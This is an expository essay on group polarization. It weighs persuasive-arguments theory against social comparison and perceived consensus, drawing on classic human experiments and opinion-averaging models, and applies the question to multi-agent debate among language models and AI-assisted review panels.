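# Group polarization in panels of language models and AI-assisted review panels: new arguments or perceived consensus?

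## What group polarization is and the two main explanations

Group polarization is a group's tendency to lean further in its initial direction after discussion. People who mildly oppose a war tend to oppose it more firmly after discussing it with each other, and people inclined to take a gamble tend to become more willing to take it. In *The Law of Group Polarization*, Sunstein (1999) called the effect one of the most robust findings about deliberating groups and considered how it might affect juries, courts and regulatory commissions. Research on it goes back to a 1961 master's thesis by James Stoner, who found that small groups recommended riskier choices than their members had recommended alone. Later experimenters found that groups became more cautious on some topics, and the direction of the shift seemed to depend on the members' initial leanings.

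Psychologists have mainly explained group polarization in two ways. Members may hear good arguments they had not thought of, or they may learn where everyone else stands and adjust their own views. The difference matters to anyone who relies on a panel's verdict, because discussion may have added knowledge if members heard new arguments, but may have added none if they became more extreme only because they saw that they agreed. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, since developers let several language models (the systems behind chatbots) read each other's answers and answer again, and a human reviewer can put one case to several models before deciding.

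### Polarization, convergence and confidence

Suppose four reviewers rate a proposal from -3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly in favour), with 0 as neutral. Before they talk, their ratings are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the group leans in favour with an average of 1.5. If they end at 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8, they have converged but not polarized, because their ratings are much closer together but the average is still 1.5. If they end at 2, 2, 2.5 and 2.7, they have converged and also polarized, because the average has risen to 2.3, further in the direction the group already favoured. Myers and Twenge, in *Social Psychology*, describe early findings on risk in similar terms, with opinions converging around a point riskier than the initial average.

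In that second case, the reviewer who started at 3 became slightly more moderate, but the group still polarized. Group polarization is a shift in the group's average, so no member has to become an extremist. It requires a neutral point, because otherwise nobody could say which way the group was leaning. Friedkin and Johnsen (2011), in *Choice Shift and Group Polarization*, use "choice shift" for any difference between the average before discussion and the average after it, and "group polarization" only for shifts in the direction the group already leaned. If the four reviewers' average had dropped from 1.5 to 0.9, they would have made a choice shift without polarizing. Experiments with simulated groups of language models, as in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), use the same definition.

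Sunstein distinguishes a group's decision from its members' private opinions, which psychologists have not always done. A group that must reach one decision may settle on an extreme point because of its decision rule. Under a unanimity rule, for instance, the most stubborn members may win. When an experimenter collects the members' private opinions again after the discussion, they may have moved less than the group's decision, or not at all.

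A confidence shift is a change in how sure a member is of an answer, and it can occur without any change in the answer itself. For example, a reviewer might rate the proposal at 2 both before and after the meeting but be much surer of that rating afterward. A change in confidence is harder to distinguish from a change in position when the position is itself a probability. Someone who goes from 70% to 93% sure that a proof is sound has become both more extreme and more confident, and experiments that ask language models for probabilities record this kind of change.

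Group polarization is a shift within one group, whereas "polarization" in politics usually means a society splitting into hostile camps. The two are connected, because groups that start on opposite sides and each become more extreme end up further apart, but a single jury can polarize with no opposing camp. Group polarization also differs from ordinary conformity, in which members would move toward the middle of the group's initial positions and the average would stay roughly where it was.

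### Persuasive arguments theory

Persuasive arguments theory, which the psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur defended in the 1970s, starts from the argument pool, meaning all the arguments on a question that members of a group could bring up. Each member knows only some of them. When the members lean one way, the pool usually leans that way too, so most of the new arguments each member hears support the side she already prefers, and she moves further towards it.

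*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) uses a small example to make the theory's predictions precise. Three people must choose between options A and B. There are seven arguments for A and four for B, all equally convincing. The effect of discussion depends on which arguments each person knows beforehand.

| How the eleven arguments are spread | Each member knows before (for A, for B) | Each knows after a full exchange | Lead of A over B |
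|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows all of them | 7, 4 | 7, 4 | stays at 3 |
| Some arguments on both sides are known to one member only | 3, 2 | 7, 4 | rises from 1 to 3 |
| A few of the arguments for A are known to one member only | 5, 4 | 7, 4 | rises from 1 to 3 |
| Most of the arguments for A are known to one member only | 3, 4 | 7, 4 | turns from -1 to 3 |

When every member already has all the information, Stasser and Titus expect discussion to reassure them and perhaps raise their confidence, but to give them little reason to change position. The next two distributions should produce group polarization, with the members starting from a weak preference for A and ending with a stronger one. In the last distribution, all three members start out preferring B, and a full exchange of information should move them to A. So the theory predicts that members will move towards the option favoured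 by the whole pool of information, which produces polarization when their partial knowledge already favours that option.

Polarization in this example also requires that each further argument add some weight of its own, so that a lead of three arguments counts for more than a lead of one. When some arguments on both sides are unshared, discussion hardly changes the ratio of arguments for A to arguments for B (3 to 2 before, 7 to 4 after), so a member who went by the ratio would barely move.

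Groups seldom exchange everything they know, and Stasser and Titus built their model on this. An argument that all the members know is more likely to come up than one that only one member knows. If each person who knows an argument mentions it with probability 30%, then in a group of three, an argument known to everyone comes up with probability 1 - 0.7^3, or about 66%, while an argument known to one person comes up with probability 30%. Members also tend to bring up information that favours the option they currently prefer. Such discussion can repeat the members' existing preferences without adding much to what anyone knows, and in the last distribution in the table, the group may never find out that A was better.

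If new arguments cause polarization, discussing a familiar public controversy should move people little, because, as Sunstein points out, they have usually heard the arguments already. On a question of fact, the group should move towards a member who knows the answer, even if she is alone, because she can often give a reason for it. Sunstein also observes that an argument persuades partly through the confidence of the person who makes it. This makes the two explanations harder to separate, because a speaker's confidence is evidence of her position as much as of her reasons for it.

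### Social comparison and three kinds of perceived consensus

Social comparison theory assumes that people want to think well of themselves and want others to think well of them. On many questions, people think one direction is more admirable. A reviewer may admire rigor, for example, and an investor may admire boldness. Each person assumes they are already a little further in that direction than their colleagues. Suppose a reviewer gives a paper a moderately severe score, believing it is stricter than most, then hears the other scores and finds that it is average or even lenient. The reviewer becomes more severe to be stricter than most again. If several reviewers do this, the panel's average score becomes more severe, even though nobody has discussed the paper.

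If social comparison causes polarization, seeing others' positions without their reasons should be enough to cause a shift. Sunstein reports that it is, though the shift is about half as large as the one discussion produces. He also notes that this does not establish the theory. Another person's position may be evidence of what is true, and someone who moves towards it may be trying to get the answer right without thinking about how she compares with others.

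Perceived consensus is a member's impression of how many others hold a position, apart from the reasons they give. It can shift the member's own position because she wants the others' approval, wants to compare well with them, or treats their agreement as evidence.

The usual terms for this come from the 1950s, when Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* separated two kinds of influence that earlier experimenters had lumped together. Normative influence is pressure to conform to the positive expectations of another person, a group or oneself. The paper defines informational influence as an influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Wanting approval is plainly normative, and treating agreement as evidence is informational. Wanting to compare well with others is mostly normative, since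 the expectations may be a person's own, but it can move that person beyond the group's position, while conformity would only move them as far as that position.

But hearing a persuasive argument is also informational influence, so the distinction between normative and informational influence does not match the distinction between the two theories of group polarization. Writers who equate these distinctions overlook the case that matters most for panels, in which a member who wants the right answer hears no new reason but becomes more extreme because others agree. Deutsch and Gerard recognized this possibility, suggesting in a footnote that a person may reasonably find agreement among three uncertain judges more reliable than the word of one.

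The three routes should respond differently to changes in the setting. Privacy should weaken the wish for approval, and Deutsch and Gerard found that people made fewer errors in the group's direction when partitions hid them from one another. Privacy should have less effect on the wish to compare well in one's own eyes. Agreement should still count as evidence in private, but not once a member learns that the others copied from one another or all relied on one source.

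Sunstein's 1999 paper gave two mechanisms for group polarization, but in Quillette's *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019) he lists three: information, social comparison and corroboration, which means having others agree with you. *Social Corroboration and Opinion Extremity* (1996) supports the role of corroboration with four studies in which people took more extreme positions after others agreed with them. Dental patients, for example, rated the comfort of a dental chair more extremely after fellow patients or the dentist had agreed with them, though they are unlikely to have heard any new arguments about the chair. In another of the studies, corroboration raised people's confidence and the amount they gave to charity.

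Researchers have long disagreed about how much social comparison contributes to polarization. Burnstein and Vinokur argued in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for polarization and that arguments alone explain it. They were responding to Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron, who held that comparison motivates people to shift and arguments make the shift easier. The dispute is hard to settle partly because persuasive arguments theory can also explain results that seem to count against it. For example, a reviewer who sees only that three colleagues gave a low mark may wonder why, reread the paper, and find a flaw. She then shifts because of a new argument, even though nobody gave her one.

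Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, proposed that people also become more extreme partly because they repeatedly state their own view, even without influence from others. Two studies supported this. Comparing a group that talks with individuals who sit silently can't separate the effect of repetition from the influence of others. Individuals who restate their opinions as often as the group members do are a better baseline.

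### When a more extreme view is justified

Some shifts towards an extreme are errors, but a simple calculation with odds shows why one cannot identify them from the shift alone.

Suppose three reviewers are judging whether a result is correct. Each starts at 50%, examines a separate piece of evidence (the proof, the data or an independent replication), and arrives at 70%. Each piece of evidence has therefore raised the odds from 1 to 7/3. When the reviewers pool their evidence, these factors multiply to give odds of (7/3)^3, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of about 93%. All three should end the discussion much more confident than they were before it, and if they averaged their estimates and stayed at 70%, they would be ignoring most of their evidence.

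Now suppose that all three read the same proof and nothing else, and each again reports 70%. The factor of 7/3 should then be counted only once, so the pooled answer is still 70%. If two of them had shared a source and the third had a separate one, the factor should be counted twice, giving odds of (7/3)^2 = 5.4 to 1, or about 84%.

This is in effect the same calculation as counting arguments in the example from Stasser and Titus. A member adds to the total by reporting evidence that only she holds, but not by reporting evidence that everybody already has. For the rule to hold, the pieces of evidence must be independent given the truth, so that an error in the data would not also have produced an error in the replication. The group must also count its starting point only once. Reviewers who all began at 70% because the author is famous, and who then found nothing either way, have no evidence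 to multiply.

If each reviewer knows that the others looked at separate evidence and reported honestly before hearing anyone else, all three can move to 93% using just the three figures of 70%, without explaining their reasoning. Perceived consensus can therefore be a good reason for a more extreme view. It is a bad reason when the evidence behind it overlaps, which the reviewers can't tell from the figures alone.

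Agreement should rationally raise confidence more when the opinions are independent, but people do not seem to respond this way. The blog post *Echo Chamber Confidence* cites an experiment in which participants received other people's estimates as advice. The advice raised their confidence when the opinions were dependent, meaning selected for closeness to the participant's own view, but not when they were independent. Participants also bet on their final estimates more often in the dependent condition (58% of the time, against 42%).

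### What repeated averaging can and cannot do

Mathematical models of opinion offer another way to tell one kind of shift from another. In the oldest common model, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, each member repeatedly replaces her position with a weighted average of the positions she sees, her own included:

new position = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + ... + wn·xn

Here x1 to xn are the current positions, and the weights w1 to wn, which can differ from member to member, are never negative and add up to 1. The model that Friedkin and Johnsen proposed adds a pull back towards each member's own starting point. With λ (a number from 0 to 1) for her openness to influence, it reads:

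new position = λ × (weighted average of current positions) + (1 - λ) × (own initial position)

Neither rule can move anyone outside the group's initial range. Let M be the highest initial position. A weighted average of numbers at or below M is also at or below M, so nobody is above M after the first round, and the same argument applies to every later round. The pull towards an initial position doesn't change this, because that position is also at or below M. By the same reasoning, nobody can move below the lowest initial position.

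The four reviewers at 0, 1, 2 and 3 show how this works. If everyone weights everyone equally, the DeGroot rule takes them all to 1.5 in a single round. Under the other rule with λ at one half, they go to 0.75, 1.25, 1.75 and 2.25 and stay there, closer together but still in disagreement, and with an average that has not moved. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, show that each member's settled opinion is then a weighted average of the opinions the group started with, and that DeGroot's model appears as the limiting case in which the pull of the starting point vanishes. (Their general equations are looser and allow weights that do not add up to 1. The bound belongs to the usual version, in which they do.)

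Averaging can still produce group polarization if some members carry more weight than others. It keeps the group inside its initial range but can move the mean within that range. Suppose the members furthest along are the most influential, so that everyone gives weights of 0.05, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.50 to the members at 0, 1, 2 and 3. All four then arrive at 2.3, the polarized average from earlier, with no new argument and no wish to outdo anyone. Friedkin, in *Choice Shift and Group Polarization*, an earlier article with the same title as the 2011 chapter, argues that unequal influence makes choice shifts ubiquitous. A modest rise in a group's average is therefore weak evidence for either of the two main theories.

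A group that leaves its initial range is more informative, because averaging cannot take it there. The three reviewers who went from 70% to 93% all started at 70%, so something else must have moved them: pooled evidence, new arguments, competition to be the strictest, or further thought that each would have done alone. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, observed groups of language models leaving their initial range, much more in some model families than in others. They attribute this to an "anchor", an internal belief that keeps pulling on each model's answers whatever its neighbours answer. If they are right, a group of models can leave its initial range with very little influence from peers.

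### A basic debate between language models

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. Pokharel and Dantu's version is a useful example because it is simple and records a probability at every step.

1. The experimenter gives the same question to every model. In their study it is a list of symptoms, and the task is to name the disease.
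2. Each of three models answers alone, with a ranked list of five diseases and a probability for each. These are the initial positions.
3. Each model then receives a new prompt with the question, its own previous answer and the previous answer of one neighbour. The three stand in a ring, so influence travels around it. In other designs every model sees every other.
4. The prompt asks the model to reconsider and rank the diseases again.
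5. The experimenter repeats the last two steps, here for five rounds, and records all the answers.

A developer who wants a single verdict adds a majority vote or an average at the end.

One round of this procedure changes several things at once. A model receives a peer's answer, along with the peer's reasons if the answers include explanations. It also rereads its own earlier answer, much as the people in the study by Brauer and colleagues repeated their own opinions. And it gets another attempt at the question, which might improve or sharpen its answer even with no peer present. Any of these could cause a shift between the first round and the last. Careful experimenters therefore include a reflection control, in which a model answers as many times as in the debate but receives no peer answers, and answer-only exposure, in which it receives the peers' answers without their reasons.

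Repeated exchanges can make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. Three models might start from even odds, each reach 70% on separate evidence, and rightly move to 93%, or odds of about 12.7 to 1, after one exchange. In the next round, each sees two peers at 93%. If all three treat those figures as new, independent evidence, each multiplies its own odds by 12.7 twice and reaches about 2,050 to 1, or 99.95%, having counted the same three pieces of evidence three times each. Copies of one model can make this error from the first round, because they learned from the same data and read the same question. Their agreement is closer to three people reading one proof than to three separate checks. It can still have some value, because copies can reason differently on different attempts and one may notice what another missed.

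### What each theory predicts

When most members of a group lean the same way and discuss a question freely, both theories predict polarization, so observing it does not favor one theory over the other. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, by Vinokur and Burnstein, considers a case where the theories predict different results, a group split into two subgroups of similar size on opposite sides. The gap between the subgroups should widen if people want to stand out in the direction their own side admires, but narrow if they respond to arguments, because each side hears many that it had not considered.

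That design is less able to rule out the third route, in which members take agreement as evidence. If two reviewers start at 70% and two at 30%, and all four treat each other's answers as independent evidence, the factors they multiply should cancel exactly and all four should move to 50%. The gap narrows here too, although nobody has shared an argument. To separate persuasive arguments from agreement taken as evidence, an experimenter has to control whether members see reasons, answers or both. The table therefore lists agreement as evidence alongside the two main theories. Its first three rows assume a group that already leans one way.

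| What members see or know | Persuasive arguments theory | Social comparison theory | Agreement treated as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others' answers only | Little or no shift, unless members work out reasons for themselves | Shift further in the favoured direction | Shift further, and more confidence, as more members agree |
| Others' arguments only, with positions hidden | Shift, if the arguments are new and convincing | Little or no shift, unless the arguments give the positions away | Little or no shift, for the same reason |
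| Others' answers, when all members already know the same arguments | Positions barely move, though confidence may rise | Shift, if members had misjudged where the others stood | Shift only if members overlook that their evidence is shared |
| A full discussion in an evenly split group | The gap narrows | The gap widens | The gap narrows, because opposing answers cancel |

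## Experiments with people that separate arguments from positions

### Choice dilemmas and political attitudes

Most of the early experiments on group polarization used a set of problems called choice dilemmas. In one, an electrical engineer has a secure job on a modest salary, and a small new company offers him more money and perhaps a share in the business, but the company may not survive. Participants tick the lowest chance of survival, such as 3 in 10, at which they think he should take the new job. A lower number means a riskier recommendation.

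In *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, Stoner had people answer choice dilemmas alone and then agree on an answer as a group. If four members individually choose 3, 5, 5 and 7 in 10, their average is 5 in 10, and a group that settles on 3 in 10 has made a risky shift. Stoner's groups made such shifts, which surprised psychologists, who expected groups to settle near the middle because of earlier experiments on conformity.

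*Ambiguity As A Mediator of Choice Shift Processes* (Hale, 1984) reviews the two decades of work that followed. When experimenters collected private answers again after the group had decided, the answers had moved closer together, and in one study they were still closer six weeks later. So members had changed their minds to some extent and were not just giving way. But some people also misread the scale. Peter Reingen showed people a dilemma with two completed answers, 1 in 10 and 7 in 10, and asked which person was taking the greater risk. Thirty percent chose the wrong one. Part of the apparent risky shift may therefore come from members finding out, as they talk, that they had read the scale backwards.

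In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni extended the research beyond risk by studying 140 male secondary-school students who discussed Charles de Gaulle and Americans, as Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology* recounts. The students, who were French, began with a favourable view of de Gaulle and an unfavourable view of Americans, and discussion strengthened both. This ruled out explaining polarization in general by something that applied only to risk, such as the idea that people gamble more freely when they share the blame for a bad outcome. The study could not distinguish the effect of persuasive arguments from that of social comparison, because the students heard each other's reasons and positions together.

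Experimenters had already tested some simpler explanations. According to Hale, people do not shift merely because time passes or because they discuss something irrelevant. People also shifted towards risk without taking part, when Helmut Lamm had them listen to a group discussion from another room or watch it through a one-way mirror. Bateson suspected that discussion causes the shift only by making people more familiar with the problem. He had some participants reconsider the dilemmas alone, noting arguments for and against each option, and they shifted about as much as the groups did. Flanders and Thistlethwaite found the same, but several later attempts to reproduce the result failed. Private reconsideration is the human counterpart of a reflection control, and because the results conflict, it may still cause some of the shift.

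Hoyt and Stoner also tested whether risky shifts come from unequal influence, which can move a group's average without any new argument. They formed groups whose members had very similar scores on the choice dilemmas, so that no member should have been much riskier than the rest. The groups still made risky shifts, about as large as those in earlier studies of mixed groups. But Hoyt and Stoner had matched members on their total scores over many dilemmas. Members could still differ widely on any single dilemma, so an influential risk-taker might have moved the others toward risk.

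### Seeing positions without hearing reasons

The simplest way to test social comparison theory is answer-only exposure, in which people answer a question, see what others answered and then answer again, with no discussion. Hale cites four studies that found no reliable shift but five reports of reliable ones. Those shifts were about half as large as the shifts after discussion, which agrees with Sunstein's figure.

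Lamm and David Myers thought that the procedure discouraged people from changing their answers. Someone who has already declared an answer may be reluctant to change it without a reason she can give, and discussion supplies such reasons. So Myers, Bach and Schreiber dropped the first answer and compared separate groups. A control group answered the dilemmas. A second group first saw how the control group's answers were distributed. A third discussed the dilemmas before seeing the response scale. The second and third groups both gave more polarized answers than the control group, so in this experiment seeing other people's positions was enough to cause a shift, and so was discussion without stated positions.

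In a later experiment, Myers added a third group to the chain. The second group saw the control group's answers and gave more extreme ones, and the third group saw the second group's answers. The third group was also more polarized than the control group, but no more so than the second. This is evidence against the idea that people always want to be slightly ahead of whatever average they see, because each group would then go further than the one before. It seems more likely that people have some ideal position in mind and stop near it, or that the third group conformed to the answers it saw.

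Social comparison theory also depends on people misjudging where others stand. More than a dozen studies tested this by asking participants for their own answer, the answer they thought the average person would give and the answer they most admired. Participants usually placed their own answer between the other two, as the theory requires, but Hale notes that this pattern appears only when people give their own answer first. In correlational studies, the gap between a person's own answer and her estimate of the average also failed to predict how far she would shift. Experimenters who formed groups based on these gaps had somewhat more success.

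*What do difference between own, admired, and attributed choices have to do...* offers another explanation for these gaps, based on two experiments with 122 women. In the first, participants' own choices were more extreme than those they predicted for others because they were more certain about their own. The second strongly suggested that people admire an extreme choice because it implies that whoever made it has good reasons. If so, someone who moves towards an extreme answer after seeing it may be responding to reasons she assumes exist, and her admiration is poor evidence that she wants to look bold.

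### Hearing reasons with positions hidden

The case for persuasive arguments theory began with Ebbesen and Bowers, who counted the risky and cautious arguments that groups produced while discussing twelve choice dilemmas. Hale reports a correlation of 0.83 between the balance of arguments and the shift towards risk or caution. This correlation is high, but it doesn't show whether the arguments caused the shift, because a group that is moving towards risk for some other reason will also tend to talk more about the advantages of risk.

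Ebbesen and Bowers played recorded discussions in which the proportion of arguments for risk ranged from 10% to 90%. The proportion predicted the direction and size of the listeners' shifts. Silverthorne controlled the arguments in live discussions by asking participants to produce arguments for the risky option, for the cautious option or for both equally. People hardly shifted when the arguments were balanced, and the shift reversed when the arguments opposed the direction in which groups usually shift on that dilemma. Vinokur and Burnstein found that arguments every member already knew did not persuade, as their theory requires.

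These methods do not hide speakers' positions very well, since a listener who hears nine arguments for risk and one against can guess where the speaker stands. Clark, Crockett and Archer had participants discuss the good and bad points of each option without revealing the probability they had chosen, and the shift was about as large as after an ordinary discussion. Defenders of social comparison replied that members could easily infer the undisclosed probabilities. Myers, Bach and Schreiber had participants discuss a dilemma before seeing the response scale, so nobody had a number in mind, but members could still notice that the others all favored the same option.

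In 1973 Burnstein and Vinokur tried to keep group members from reliably inferring each other's positions from their arguments. They told participants that some members would have to argue for a position they did not hold, so that the group would hear many positions. In one condition, every member actually argued for her own position. If the deception worked, members heard sincere arguments but could not tell whether the speaker believed them. The groups still polarized on all but one of the dilemmas.

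According to Hale, Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron objected that only 14% of the participants had no idea which positions the others held, while 23% correctly guessed that everyone was arguing sincerely. When Sanders and Baron repeated the experiment, they found a shift on only one of five dilemmas. The failed replication is the more serious problem, because both theories predict that the groups would polarize as usual even if members had seen through the deception completely. The failure to polarize suggests that the procedure gives unstable results, and it doesn't favor social comparison over persuasive arguments.

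In their second experiment, Burnstein and Vinokur set arguments against positions. They told all the members to argue for the mirror image of their own position, so that a member who favoured risk argued for caution. Everybody knew this and could work out where the others stood. On dilemmas that usually produce a shift towards caution, positions should have pushed members towards caution and arguments should have pushed them towards risk. Overall, answers on these dilemmas moved towards risk. On dilemmas that usually produce a shift towards risk, answers moved slightly, but not reliably, towards risk, although the arguments favoured caution.

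This result gives some support to the explanation based on arguments, but less than a clean reversal on both sets of dilemmas would have. Sanders and Baron pointed out that the shift on the cautious dilemmas was reliable only for the total, not for any single dilemma. They also suspected that arguing against one's own view changes that view. Hale found this second objection less convincing, because if role-playing changes people's views by leading them to consider new arguments, the arguments still caused the change.

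In an experiment with Yaacov Trope, the same two psychologists gave participants either five or twenty-five arguments and showed them either one or five positions. More arguments produced larger shifts. Shifts were also larger with five positions than with one, but that difference was not reliable overall. People who saw five positions with only a few arguments still shifted reliably, so positions may matter most when arguments are scarce. The two effects are also hard to compare, because nobody knows whether going from five arguments to twenty-five is a stronger or weaker manipulation than going from one position to five.

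### A position suggests arguments, and an argument reveals a position

Suppose you learn that three people would advise the engineer to take the job even if the company had only a 1 in 10 chance of surviving. You may wonder what they noticed that you missed, and think of a reason yourself, perhaps that a good engineer can always find another job and so would lose little if the company failed. You then accept more risk because of an argument, although you were shown only positions. Now suppose instead that someone mentions the engineer's good prospects elsewhere but gives no number. You have heard only an argument, but you can guess that she would advise him to take the job, and if two others nod, you can guess their positions too.

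So participants shown only positions can still think of arguments, and those shown only arguments can still guess the positions. Each side used this to explain the other's results. Defenders of persuasive arguments theory could say that Myers's participants had invented reasons for the answers they saw, and defenders of social comparison theory could say that people in the argument-only conditions had worked out what the speakers thought.

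In a 1975 experiment, Burnstein and Vinokur tried to separate the effect of knowing others' positions from the effect of thinking of arguments. All the participants learned what others had chosen. Some then thought of further arguments about the same dilemmas, while others worked on something irrelevant. Only those who had thought about the dilemmas shifted. Burnstein and Vinokur concluded that knowing others' positions matters only because it prompts people to think of arguments.

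But comparing yourself with others also takes thought. Sanders and Baron's version of social comparison did not treat it as a reflex, and Hale points out that an irrelevant task could have stopped people from considering what the others' choices meant for them. The experiment therefore shows that people have to think before others' positions influence them, but not what they have to think about.

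Another possible way to separate arguments from positions is to record people's thoughts. Vinokur, Trope and Burnstein asked participants to write down their reasons and divided these into reasons about consequences (the company may fail, the salary is higher) and reasons about the merit of the act itself (it is good to be bold). They argued that social comparison should produce many reasons of the second kind, because people would be measuring themselves against an ideal of boldness or prudence. About 70% of the reasons concerned consequences and fewer than 10% concerned the merit of the act. Reasons about consequences also correlated with the shift at 0.63, while the correlation for reasons about merit was 0.16 and not reliable. This is useful evidence if people report their motives accurately, but someone who became bolder to keep up with the others would probably still write that the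 salary was higher.

Sanders and Baron proposed a compromise in which social comparison motivates people to shift and arguments help them do so, perhaps by giving them a respectable reason. Burnstein and Vinokur rejected this in their reply, *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, but they also speculated about how their theory might extend to settings where arguments are scarce. Those settings are the hardest for their theory to explain, because people there have little to exchange except their positions.

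The compromise is more plausible than the claim that comparison plays no part, because positions alone often produced some shift. But most of these experiments do not account for the possibility that participants take agreement as evidence, and showing them only other people's answers cannot distinguish this from a wish to compare well. An experimenter could distinguish the two by showing participants five recommendations of the new job, then telling some of them that the five people had answered independently and others that four had copied the fifth. Learning of the copying should remove the agreement's value as evidence without removing the wish to keep up with the others.

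### Groups in which the theories disagree

*Depolarization of attitudes in groups* avoids part of the problem by changing the composition of the group. In two experiments, Vinokur and Burnstein put 455 undergraduates into groups with similar numbers on each side of a question. The two subgroups moved much closer together, although social comparison theory predicts that they would move apart. The average also shifted towards the more popular side, as in ordinary polarization, but by much less.

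A group's average can become more extreme even as its subgroups move closer together. In an invented example, three members start at +2 and three at -1 on a scale from -3 to +3, so the average is 0.5 and the gap between the subgroups is 3. After discussion, the first three are at 1.2 and the others at 0.2. The average has risen to 0.7, but the gap has shrunk to 1. An observer who recorded only the average would conclude that the group had polarized slightly and would miss the much larger convergence between the subgroups.

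This is probably the best evidence against social comparison as the main cause, because it contradicts a direct prediction of that theory. A defender could still say that members compared themselves with the whole group rather than with their own side, which would make some narrowing less surprising. The subgroups also converged less on more popular topics. Vinokur and Burnstein took this as support for their theory, since people have already heard most of the arguments on a popular topic. But people may also hold firmer views on such topics and give less weight to anyone else's answer, whatever reasons come with it.

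Laughlin and Earley found that the two theories also make different predictions about how groups reach a decision. On their reading, social comparison predicts that the majority should win on every dilemma that produces a moderate or large shift. Under persuasive arguments theory, the argument pool heavily favours one option on dilemmas that produce large shifts, so two members who support that option should be enough to persuade the group, even against a majority. According to Hale, the results matched persuasive arguments theory. Two supporters of the favoured option were the best predictor of the outcome on dilemmas with large shifts, and the majority was the best predictor on those with moderate shifts.

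An advantage of the test is that nobody has to hide anything. However, it measures what groups decide, and members of a group that reaches an extreme decision may privately have moved less. It also shows that the number of members on each side before a discussion can be a poor predictor of the result.

### Repeating one's own view

Members of a discussion group talk as well as listen. Tesser and Cowan (1975), in *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, started from an earlier finding that people who think about something develop more polarized attitudes towards it than people who are distracted. They suggested that thinking produces more ideas that agree with a person's initial attitude. Stating an opinion repeatedly might have the same effect, but we can't tell from an ordinary discussion, because the people who talk most about an issue usually also hear most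 about it.

Brauer and colleagues designed a discussion in which speaking and listening varied separately. Their first study put 140 students in 35 groups of four whose members all leaned the same way on five political issues, such as national health care. The students met in pairs for fifteen one-minute encounters. In each encounter one student spoke for 30 seconds on an assigned issue, and then the other spoke, usually on a different one. A student might speak six times on one issue and never on another, and how often she spoke on an issue was almost uncorrelated (0.06) with how often she heard about it.

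Afterwards the students rated the issues on a 29-point scale, whose extremes are 14 points from the middle. After adjusting for initial differences, their ratings averaged 5.81 points from the middle on issues they had discussed and 4.84 on issues they had not. Each additional statement a student made on an issue added about 0.09 points to this distance. Each additional person she heard from added about 0.21 points, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). Hearing about the issue more often, regardless of how many people spoke, had no reliable effect.

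These figures allow a rough estimate of how much speaking and listening each contributed. Under the schedule, on each of the five issues, a student spoke an average of 2.6 times and listened to an average of 1.4 people. At the estimated rates, speaking adds about 0.23 points (2.6 × 0.09) and listening about 0.29 (1.4 × 0.21), out of a total difference of 0.97. The estimates are too imprecise to show which contributed more, and they leave nearly half of the difference unexplained. Still, the two contributions seem comparable, which neither of the main theories predicts.

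A second statement from the same person adds little evidence that others agree. A statement from someone new adds more, but that person is also more likely to have a new argument. Brauer and colleagues say that their data do not show whether the evidence of agreement or the new arguments mattered.

They then looked at what the students had said. In groups where speaking had a larger effect, members more often picked up and used each other's arguments (a correlation of 0.62). They had transcribed only 16 groups, chosen from those with the largest and smallest effects, and selecting extremes tends to exaggerate a correlation. So they tested the idea experimentally in a second study, with 46 groups of three students in a freer 16-minute discussion. In half the groups, they secretly told one member to repeat the others' arguments as often as possible. In the rest, they told one member to avoid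 repeating the others' arguments, give no sign of agreement and offer arguments of her own.

Repeatedly stating an opinion had a larger effect on a student's attitude when one member of the group had been told to reuse the others' arguments. This looks more like corroboration than persuasion by new arguments, because a student who hears her own argument again learns nothing new about the issue, only that someone found the argument good enough to use. However, the two kinds of group did not differ reliably in how much they polarized overall, perhaps because the extra arguments in one condition made up for the extra agreement in the other. The groups also differed less than their instructions suggest. In the ten discussions that the experimenters checked, members reused each other's arguments an average of 11 times when one of them had been told to and 6 times when everyone had been told not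 to.

### Identification with a group

Self-categorization theory offers a different explanation of why positions matter. It holds that people who think of themselves as members of a group conform to their idea of its typical member, and that this idea depends on which other groups they have in mind. If the other groups are cautious, the typical member of their own group seems bolder than its actual average, because boldness sets the group apart. Members who conform to this imagined position therefore polarize.

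In 1990 Hogg, Turner and Davidson tested the theory with choice dilemmas. Participants answered before discussion, as a group, and again after discussion. The researchers expected a group that faced a riskier group to move towards caution, one that faced a more cautious group to move towards risk, and one that faced both to converge on its own average. The results supported the theory.

Persuasive arguments theory would have to explain why the presence of a different group changes the outcome when the dilemma stays the same. One explanation might be that a riskier rival brings arguments for caution to mind, but that reasoning is circular again. In self-categorization, unlike ordinary social comparison, people don't try to outdo fellow members. They aim at the same imagined position, so they should converge as well as polarize. Experimenters usually do find convergence, but it would also be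 expected if people were exchanging arguments.

### Pooling the results, and questions of fact and value

In 1986 Daniel Isenberg combined results from researchers on both sides in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of separate studies. He found substantial evidence for both processes and concluded that each could operate without the other. That contradicts Burnstein and Vinokur's claim that arguments alone explain polarization. *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization*, which covers eleven experiments conducted mostly in West Germany, also reports support for both theories, with somewhat more for persuasive arguments.

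Pooling studies makes an estimate more precise, but it can't remove a flaw that the studies share. If people in answer-only conditions invented arguments, an average over many such conditions includes the effect of those arguments. A larger average effect for arguments also wouldn't show that arguments contribute more to polarization in ordinary discussions, because the size of an effect depends on how strongly each experimenter varied the cause. A participant who reads twenty-five arguments gets much more material than one who sees a few marks on a scale. Isenberg's conclusion that both processes occur is safer than any ranking of the two.

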